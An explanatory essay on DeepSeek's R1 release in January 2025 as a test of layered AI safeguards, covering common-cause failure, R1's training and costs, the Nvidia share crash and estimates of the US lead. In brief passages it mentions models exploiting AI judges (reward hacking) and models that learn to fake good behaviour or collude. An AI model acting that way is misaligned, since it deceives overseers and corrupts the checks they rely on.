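# The DeepSeek Shock of January 2025 as a Test of Layered AI Safeguards

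## Layered safeguards and how they can fail together

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Within days investors, officials and AI researchers were arguing about how far ahead the United States was, whether its limits on chip sales to China worked, and whether American companies could still be careful and stay competitive. The episode became known as the DeepSeek shock. AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and promises meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. It relies on several protections at once, and the shock affected many of them in the same week.

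Governments and companies use several layers of safeguards, each meant to hold if the others fail, because no single one is reliable enough. Engineers call this defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares it with protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through but together cut the risk a great deal. The layers are often pictured as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Some layers are technical. A developer can monitor the prompts that go into a model, the computations inside it and the answers that come out, as the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes. Others lie outside the model, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack.

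Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as layers of "independent safeguards". The approach depends largely on that independence, an assumption few people had tested in AI governance before R1.

### Six layers in early January 2025

The DeepSeek shock touched six layers. Some were already at work in early January 2025, and others were closer to hopes.

- A US lead over China would buy time. American developers who were well ahead could slow down to make a dangerous model safe and still finish first. People measure this lead either in months of model capability or as a ratio of compute, meaning the chips and computing time that go into training and running AI models.
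- Export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, would keep Chinese developers short of compute.
- Restraint between rival states would lower the pressure on each of them to cut corners. Its opposite is race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win.
- Government safety bodies, such as the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023, would let states test the most capable models for themselves.
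- Companies' safety commitments would tie precautions to test results. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks: rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what protections they trigger. (The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that build them.)
- Closed model weights would keep a developer in control of its own model after release. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a company that holds them on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model.

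R1 was an open-weight model, which means anyone could download, run and modify its weights, and DeepSeek could not recall it. Even when a developer keeps a model's weights closed, a rival can try to copy its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs and doesn't require access to the weights.

A plan from before R1 shows most clearly how much these layers depended on one another. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that democracies needed a healthy lead over China on the way to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. With a two-year lead they could "cash in" part of it, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment or moving a large fraction of their compute to safety research, but with only two months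 they would have "no margin at all for safety". He thought any safety treaty would be unstable in a tight race because each side would gain too much by breaking the agreement. He also expected the lead to disappear unless American companies protected their secrets and model weights from theft.

In this plan, closed weights protect the lead, and both caution at home and safety rules abroad depend on it. The lead is an example of a shared premise, a belief on which several safeguards rest, so doubt about it weakens them all. Aschenbrenner spoke for one camp. Someone who thought that an agreement with China could come first, or that a safety institute's tests were worth having whoever was ahead, would have seen the safeguards as less dependent on the lead and had less to fear from news about it.

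Planned additions to two of the layers also depended on a single rule. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put new controls on advanced chips and on certain closed model weights into one rule, which it announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* that the Bureau later said it would rescind the rule and would not enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025. That decision cancelled the additions to both layers but left the older chip controls in place.

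### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

Nuclear engineers have worked on the problem of safeguards failing together since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". In AI governance, the equivalent is several safeguards failing because of one event or a condition they share.

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes two pressure sensors that can each break independently. But both read the pressure through the same small opening in the pipe, so if solids plug it, neither can detect high pressure. The slides separate the root cause (the solids) from the coupling factor that exposes both sensors to it (the shared opening). For AI safeguards, R1 is a candidate root cause and a shared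 premise about the US lead is a candidate coupling factor. An engineer can add a second opening without doing anything about the solids, and a policymaker can in principle base a safeguard on something other than the lead without doing anything about Chinese AI.

Engineers still have no generally accepted definition of common-cause failure. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, requires the failures to fall within a critical period and to be "first-in-line", meaning that no component fails because another failed before it. This rules out cascades. If R1 had shortened the US lead, companies had cut their safety testing to keep up, and government institutes had then received models too late to examine them, that would have been a cascade. A common-cause failure would have occurred if R1 had directly led companies to test less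 and the government to shrink its institute. The difference matters because protecting the first layer can stop a cascade but does nothing for layers that an outside event hits directly.

Coincidence is harder to rule out, because layers can weaken in the same months for unrelated reasons. Donald Trump took office on the day R1 was released. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (Lintz, 2025), an essay that urged people in AI safety to rethink their plans, listed DeepSeek's achievements among seven developments that made many governance strategies obsolete. The others included the new presidency, forecasts that human-level AI would arrive sooner, and enormous spending on data centres. The change of president could also have been a common cause that affected several layers at once, without R1 playing a part.

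### What a shared cause does to the odds

Layering is meant to reduce the chance that a threat gets past every safeguard. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a threat is the product of each layer's chance of missing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains this rule and a complaint that people rarely apply it: "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

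If five layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, which has a 5% chance of occurring and takes down every layer when it does. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, so anyone who inspected the layers one by one would notice no difference. The chance that all of them fail becomes

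c + (1 − c)qⁿ

where c is the chance of the shared cause, n is the number of layers, and q is the chance that a layer fails for reasons of its own when the shared cause is absent. To keep each layer's total at 10%, c + (1 − c)q must equal 0.10. With c at 0.05, that makes q equal to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. For five layers the formula gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵. The second term is about four in ten million, so the answer is 5% for all practical purposes, some 5,000 times the figure for independent layers.

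This is a simple relative of the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the example it is 50%, which is very high by engineering standards. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, yields values from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the kind of component. Much smaller shares than 50% still do most of the damage:

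| Share of each layer's failures that come from the shared cause | Chance that all five layers fail | Chance that all six fail, if someone adds another layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 50% | about 1 in 20 | about 1 in 20 |

A sixth layer makes the system ten times safer if the layers fail independently, but adds almost nothing if they share a cause of failure. Anyone improving such a system should look for what the layers have in common before adding more.

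The model assumes that the shared cause defeats every layer, but a political shock may well spare some. If the same 5% event defeated each layer only half the time, with each layer's overall failure rate still at 10%, all five would fail about once in 640 cases. That is far less often than one in 20, but still more than 150 times as often as if the layers failed independently. Nobody has measured any of these numbers for export controls or company promises, so the arithmetic can show only how much the chance of total failure depends on them.

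### Shared weaknesses in technical safeguards

Researchers have begun to ask the same question about methods for aligning AI, which means making models behave as their developers intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) used the existing literature to judge which of seven conditions could cause each of seven alignment methods to fail. They found that three of the cheapest methods have nearly the same weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from a different AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, including very large or sudden jumps in capability and models that learn early on to fake good behaviour. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training process that all three use.

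In Dung and Mai's table, the methods with the fewest weaknesses are also the most expensive or reduce performance the most. They expect private companies to avoid these methods for fear of falling behind, so a tighter race could weaken even the purely technical layers. They call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out governance controls. It is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which the table lists as not prone to deception or to collusion between AI systems, while the text says it may be prone to both.

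Experiments on software give firmer evidence that systems that look different can share a weakness. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to one specification did not fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the test with 48 programs that five AI coding agents wrote in three languages, using 23 models. They also found substantial common failure, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts. Governance layers differ from one another far more than two programs for the same task. An export rule and a company's testing policy have different authors and different legal force, but they can still fail together if they rest on the same beliefs.

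### Four questions for each layer

To tell a common-cause failure from a cascade or a coincidence, it helps to ask the same things about every layer.

1. Did the layer change within six months of R1's release, that is, by about 20 July 2025?
2. Did the people who changed it cite DeepSeek?
3. Was the change already under way before 20 January?
4. Did the change last?

The six-month window is a judgement call. It gives an agency time to rewrite a policy or a company time to revise its framework, but a legislature may need longer, and a longer window takes in more unrelated events. The second question is the most informative but also the easiest to misread. A politician who had always disliked regulation could cite DeepSeek because it was in the news, while an official preoccupied with it could leave it out of a formal notice. The second question therefore has to be asked together with the one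 about earlier plans. If a draft from the previous autumn already contained the change, R1 at most sped it up. The last question tests whether the response was a panic or a lasting shift.

A yes to the first question can mean either that a layer has failed or only that people have lost faith in it. Export controls fail if Chinese developers get the compute that the rules exist to deny them. People could lose faith in the controls after reading about a cheap Chinese model, even while the rules were still holding Chinese developers back. A layer can also fail while people still trust it. Safety engineers worry about such failures because they stay hidden until a test exposes them. If the US lead had already shrunk by the end of 2024, then R1 revealed that failure and did not cause it.

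A mechanical relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not the operator trusts it, but most of the six layers depend on people's confidence in them. Officials have to keep enforcing an export rule, and a company has to keep honouring a voluntary promise. If enough of them decide that a safeguard no longer works, they can stop maintaining it, and it then fails even if they were wrong at first.

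## What DeepSeek released and how markets reacted

In January 2025 investors and officials heard that R1 matched o1, the leading reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, and that it had cost about $6 million to train. The first claim was nearly true. The $6 million was roughly the computing cost of the final training runs, but building a company that could carry them out cost far more.

### DeepSeek and V3

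DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, began as a side project of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. In 2021, when American export limits were looser, High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100 chips from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. The fund later turned the project into a separate company, according to Wccftech, which drew on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose language model on which it built R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the trained weights) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Much of the network consists of small "experts", and V3 sends each token to just a few, which avoids most of the computation a model its size would otherwise need. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at low precision and arranged for chips to exchange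 data while they were still calculating. That overlap mattered because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips Nvidia made for China with the computing power of its H100 but slower connections to other chips.

Specialists had expected much of this. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) notes that Google had used the expert design for translation in 2020 and that DeepSeek had published its version in January 2024. Verdict reported that DeepSeek launched a preview of R1 in November 2024. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rated that preview about equal to OpenAI's preview of o1 on several maths and problem-solving tests.

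### How DeepSeek trained R1

A base model such as V3-Base has learned to continue text. Developers usually teach it to solve problems by having it imitate worked solutions that people have written. DeepSeek first tried leaving that stage out. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental model, R1-Zero, that went straight from V3-Base to reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. One training step went like this:

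1. The model received 32 questions in maths, coding, science or logic and wrote 16 separate attempts at each, with its reasoning first and its answer after.
2. A program scored every attempt. In maths, an answer that matched the reference answer earned 1 and any other earned 0. Code had to pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to attempts that kept to the required layout.
3. The program compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question.
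4. An update to the weights made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far a single update could move the model.

The comparison uses a simple formula:

A = (r − m) ÷ s

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all 16 rewards for that question. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and all of them keep to the layout. Each right answer then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update strongly favors the few successes. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimization. An older and more common method uses a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. Comparing attempts with one another makes that second model unnecessary.

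R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, or more than five million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024, a demanding American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (the first version of the paper, in January, gave 71.0%). Its answers also grew much longer. Nobody had shown it how to check its work, but it began to write "wait" and go back over its earlier reasoning, mostly after training step 8,000. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

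R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. It first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions, which people and V3 had produced by rewriting R1-Zero's correct ones. It then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and similar tasks, and trained on the whole set. Finally, it applied more reinforcement learning, partly with AI judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, again because it feared reward hacking.

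The scores at each stage show that the reasoning ability came from reinforcement learning. Training on the readable solutions left the model at 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. The next round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs questions whose answers a program can check, and nobody can write such a program for an essay.

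### R1 against o1

In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 and o1 scored similarly on maths, competitive programming and fixing software bugs, but o1 did better on graduate-level science, code editing and short factual questions.

| | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition-style maths) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 96.3% | 96.6% |
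| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.55 | $15 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $60 |

DeepSeek ran R1's tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Outside evidence soon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. By 24 January, R1 was tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model, after the site adjusted for the answers' length and formatting.

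R1 differed from o1 far more in price than in ability. VentureBeat compared the prices in R1's release notice (DeepSeek, 2025) with o1's, which were about 27 times higher. Because R1's weights were open, anyone with enough chips could also run it and sell access. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the cost of renting chips therefore set a ceiling on the price that no single seller controlled.

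### What the $6 million covered

DeepSeek published its costs in two parts, almost nine months apart. Both assume that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Training stage | H800 hours | Cost | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | December 2024 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | December 2024 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 | December 2024 |
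| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | September 2025 |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 | September 2025 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | September 2025 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 | |

The V3 rows add up to $5.576 million, which people rounded to $6 million in January. That figure covered only V3. The first R1 paper gave no costs, as Heise's *Deepseek-R1* notes, and DeepSeek supplied them only when *Nature* had the work peer-reviewed. The R1 rows add up to $294,000, a figure that was also misunderstood. The line under the headline of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said DeepSeek had made R1 for $300,000, although the article explains that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

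The table leaves out many costs. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its figure excluded earlier research and trial runs of designs and data. For R1, it also ran preparatory experiments on a smaller model using A100 chips, which are not counted in the table's H800 hours. The table uses rental prices rather than the cost of buying and housing thousands of chips, and it omits salaries. It also omits the development of an earlier R1-series model whose outputs were used in V3's final training.

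AI companies commonly use most of their research and development compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found this at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

On 31 January, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with more chips on order, all shared with High-Flyer. It estimated spending of $1.6 billion on servers and another $944 million on operating them. A summary by OODA Loop gives about 50,000 chips of the same Nvidia generation, with at least $500 million spent on the chips themselves and $1.3 billion on servers in total. DeepSeek has not published figures that would confirm or refute these estimates.

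The $1.6 billion and $5.576 million figures can both be correct because they measure different things, although TechSpot reported the first as the "true costs" behind the second. The $1.6 billion is the price of a fleet of machines that High-Flyer and DeepSeek also used for trading, research and serving customers. The $5.576 million is the rent for under two months on 2,048 of those machines, about 4% of the larger estimate of the fleet. Epoch AI found that the chips would have had to run at only about 23% of their peak speed to do V3's reported computation. V3 outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B with about half the compute, which Epoch AI attributed to V3's better design.

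Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, quotes estimates of other companies' training costs that allow a fairer comparison: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These are 13 to 33 times the total for V3 and R1. But all three models are older, and training costs fall every year, so the ratios alone cannot show whether R1 cost less than the trend would predict.

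DeepSeek might also have saved money by training on a rival's outputs, as OpenAI suggested on 29 January. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they accepted that V3's web training data contained text written by other companies' models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told *Scientific American* that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't copied OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the recipe was good enough without doing so.

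### From release to crash, 20 to 31 January 2025

The sharp fall in share prices came a full week after the release. Mercer and colleagues, who wrote their account at the start of February, recorded most of these events:

- **Monday 20 January:** DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it commercially and train other models on its outputs. It added six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a reasoning model of its own, Kimi k1.5, on the same day.
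- **Wednesday 22 January:** ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released Doubao-1.5-pro, a cheap competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- **Friday 24 January:** R1 stood level with o1 at the top of the adjusted Chatbot Arena ranking.
- **Saturday 25 January:** Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a small-scale repeat of R1-Zero. With only 8,000 maths problems they doubled a much smaller model's AIME score, from 16.7% to 33.3%.
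- **Monday 27 January:** Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for one day.
- **Wednesday 29 January:** OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have improperly trained on its models' outputs.
- **Friday 31 January:** OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and SemiAnalysis published its estimates of DeepSeek's spending.

The $5.576 million figure had been public for a month before the crash, so the cost alone cannot explain the timing. Market commentary reported by Taboga suggests that investors reacted after seeing how many people were using R1 and reading outside analysts' assessments of it. The dates are consistent with this. On 20 January, nearly all the evidence for R1's quality came from DeepSeek. A week later, users had voted it level with o1, an outside team had made part of the method work, and DeepSeek's app was climbing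 the download charts. By early February it was at the top in Britain, the United States and China. The weekend probably made the fall sharper too, because investors had two days to read and argue before they could trade American shares.

### What investors were selling

Taboga measured price changes from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, one trading day for American shares. Nvidia fell 17.0%, and the main index of American-listed semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 3.0%, and the broader S&P 500 only 1.5%.

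In Taboga's interpretation, investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs. If a company could train a model near the frontier for a few million dollars, forecasts of chip sales and the spending plans based on them were too high. The share prices of Nvidia's large customers support his interpretation. Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, while Microsoft fell 2.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent company, 4.2%. Meta was building competing models, so investors who mainly feared that China was overtaking American AI developers would have had little reason to buy its shares, unless they thought it could now get the same results with fewer chips. The fall in Nvidia's shares is therefore weak evidence that investors had changed their minds about the US lead.

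Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of DeepSeek's release. They are raw price changes, not adjusted for other news, and companies were reporting earnings at the time. Such news could have deepened or softened the losses, so he does not accept the figures even as upper limits on the effect. He also calls the exact dates of the window somewhat arbitrary. Nvidia fell more than eleven times as much as the S&P 500, which makes a general market scare an unlikely explanation, but nobody can say how many of the 17 percentage points were due to R1.

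### Chip demand after the crash

Demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, 86% more than the $44 billion it had earned a year earlier. SemiAnalysis had doubted the pessimists from the start. OODA Loop quotes its argument that DeepSeek's models had already increased demand and that the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips showed this.

Taboga attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when each use becomes cheaper. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models, handled about 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion a week in July 2026. Over the same period, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American developers rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to about 13 trillion, even though their share of traffic fell from 64% to 23%. OpenRouter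 is only one marketplace and was attracting new users, so its traffic grew faster than AI use as a whole.

R1 was also a reasoning model, a type that needs more computing per question because it may write thousands of tokens before it answers. DeepSeek allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens for each test problem. Investors focused on how little computing R1 had needed in training and gave less weight to how much it would need to answer users' questions.

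The prediction that week that efficient models would leave the world with too many chips proved wrong within about a year. Chips were still scarce and valuable, so the crash gave officials no good reason to think that limiting China's chip supply had become pointless. Nvidia's later revenue does not prove that every seller on 27 January was wrong, since a 17% fall in the share price is compatible with an expectation of slower growth, and Nvidia might have sold even more without R1.

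## The belief that the United States was far ahead

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares were mostly worried about demand for chips, but people in AI policy worried more about how far ahead American developers really were.

### How a lead buys time

If the leading developer pauses to make a model safe while its closest rival keeps working at its old pace, the leader loses one month of its lead for each month it pauses. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner gave the example of a developer with a two-year lead pausing for six months, which would leave it 18 months ahead. With a seven-month lead, the same pause would leave the developer one month ahead, and with a four-month lead, it would end up two months behind.

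The leader has to know roughly how large its lead is, or it may pause for too long or not dare to pause at all. The other American companies have to pause too, because a lead over China does not protect American companies from each other. Copying makes it harder to estimate how long the leader can pause, because a rival that learns from the leader's released models has less to learn from during the pause.

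A developer can also use a lead to go faster. In the week of the crash, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI systems can eventually help build better ones, so a temporary lead might become "a durable advantage". To gain that advantage, the leader would have to keep building during the months that Aschenbrenner wanted to be able to spend on safety.

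### Estimates before and after R1

In his essay on AI safety plans from early 2025, Lintz recalled what people in the field had generally believed before R1 and gave his own revised figure. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025) reported an assessment that Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published in March.

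| Source | US lead | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| The common view before R1, as Lintz recalled it | about 2 years | AI in general |
| Lintz, early 2025 | 3–12 months | AI in general |
| Amodei, January 2025 | 7–10 months | the age of the US models that V3 came close to |
| Allen, March 2025 | no more than 1–2 years | the longest lead the US could realistically expect, even with very strict export controls |

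Lintz's first figure was hearsay, and he called the second unclear, partly because American companies keep their best models private. Allen's number was a ceiling on future leads, so the gap at the time could have been much smaller. Amodei's figure is for V3, the base model, not R1. He thought R1 had roughly reproduced the results of o1, which OpenAI had released in full only a month earlier. He argued that because reasoning models were so new, any company with a strong base model could make a good one cheaply, but that this would stop once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training models to reason.

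### Was V3's low cost on trend?

Amodei's main argument was that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. It has four steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about 4x a year. Amodei called this a guess.
2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so a model as good as Sonnet should by now cost 3–4x less.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Amodei put the difference at about 2x, meaning that a developer would need only half as much compute to reach V3's level as to reach theirs.
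4. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models.

V3's published training cost was $5.576 million, and eight times that is about $45 million. Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $20 million, that was about 3.6 times as much as V3, and if it cost $50 million, about 9 times as much.

The expected saving is just as uncertain. Amodei used 4x, the top of his 3–4x range, which assumes a full year of falling costs, although he described the American models as only 7 to 10 months older than V3. His team had published a lower rate of progress in 2020, 1.68x a year, but that figure covered only better algorithms, and he believed progress had sped up since.

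| Assumptions | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| 4x a year for 12 months, V3 2x worse | 8x |
| 4x a year for 7–10 months, V3 2x worse | 4.5–6.3x |
| 4x a year for 12 months, V3 equally good | 4x |
| 1.68x a year for 12 months, V3 2x worse | 3.4x |

Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for V3 and 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Sonnet, a ratio of almost exactly eight. The match is less impressive than it looks because Epoch AI labels the Sonnet figure speculative. Anthropic has not disclosed the cost, so any outside estimate may itself rely on hints like Amodei's.

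The weakest input is the claim that V3 was 2x worse than Sonnet. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 130.0 and 134.1, while V3's March 2025 update scores 136.5. DeepSeek had three more months to work on that update, and the update's margin of error overlaps with the later Sonnet's, so the scores do not establish how good the December model was. Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests and on real-world coding, where he said Sonnet remained much better. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the expected saving falls to 4x, and an actual saving of 8x would put DeepSeek well ahead of the trend.

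Amodei had a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's, gains if export controls hold Chinese rivals back, and needs investors to believe that expensive training is still worthwhile. He was also the only person in the argument who knew what Sonnet had cost. Even so, V3's cost was within about a factor of three of the trend on any of these assumptions, and the inputs would have to be very wrong to support the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

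The argument is a weaker defense of the belief in a long lead. If efficiency improves 4x a year, a company whose methods were two years out of date would need 16 times as much compute as an up-to-date one to train an equally good model. If DeepSeek was on trend, as Amodei argued, it was far less than two years behind in efficiency. He accepted that a Chinese company had, for the first time, been the first to show the expected fall in costs, and that this change was important.

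### Did the lead shrink, or only the belief in it?

American companies developed every model that set a new high on Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If those figures are right, people who were planning around a two-year American lead in 2024 were already mistaken.

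The real gap became very small in January 2025 but then grew. Epoch AI has scored the American reasoning models that set records, so each Chinese model can be placed between the American models that scored just above and just below it. The gap is somewhere between the ages of those two American models at the time the Chinese model was released.

| Chinese model | Score | American models just below and above | Gap on release |
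|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 139.3 | o1-mini (September 2024), o1 (December 2024) | 1–4 months |
| R1, updated (May 2025) | 141.8 | o1-mini (September 2024), o1 (December 2024) | 5–8 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | 145.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), o3 (April 2025) | 3–4 months |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 145.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), o3 (April 2025) | about 7 months |

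The scores have margins of error of two or three points, enough to change the order of some of these models. But the up-and-down pattern is to be expected, because a gap measured in months grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. People who revised their estimates in the last week of January 2025 did so when the gap was at one of its lowest points.

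They were also comparing released models. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1, but did not release it until April. The released version scores 146.8, more than seven points above R1. American models were improving by about 14 points a year, so seven points was about six months of progress. The December version may have been weaker, but R1 was probably closer to the models Americans could use than to the best ones their companies had.

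Government testing supports the view that the gap persisted. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared R1, its May update and DeepSeek's newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than V3.1.

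### The gap in capability by late 2026

CAISI later began to express the gap in months. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI fits these numbers to all the results at once, with equal weight for each of five subjects, and then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability.

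By this method CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 matched models only two months old. The difference came from the choice of tests. On three maths benchmarks V4 scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. On CAISI's own private software benchmark, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%. CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. CAISI was not simply trying to make a rival look bad either, since it found V4 cheaper to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

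Other Chinese models came closer during the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2, released in June, comparable to an American model from six months earlier, and in cybersecurity to one from four months earlier. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a much weaker result for K3 in cybersecurity. Testers asked models to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 on none.

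In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed the model more or less at the frontier on benchmarks where models write software in many steps. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2 but had much more training after the base stage. Amodei had expected heavier spending on that later training to shut most companies out. Some 18 months later it had not done so, at least for coding.

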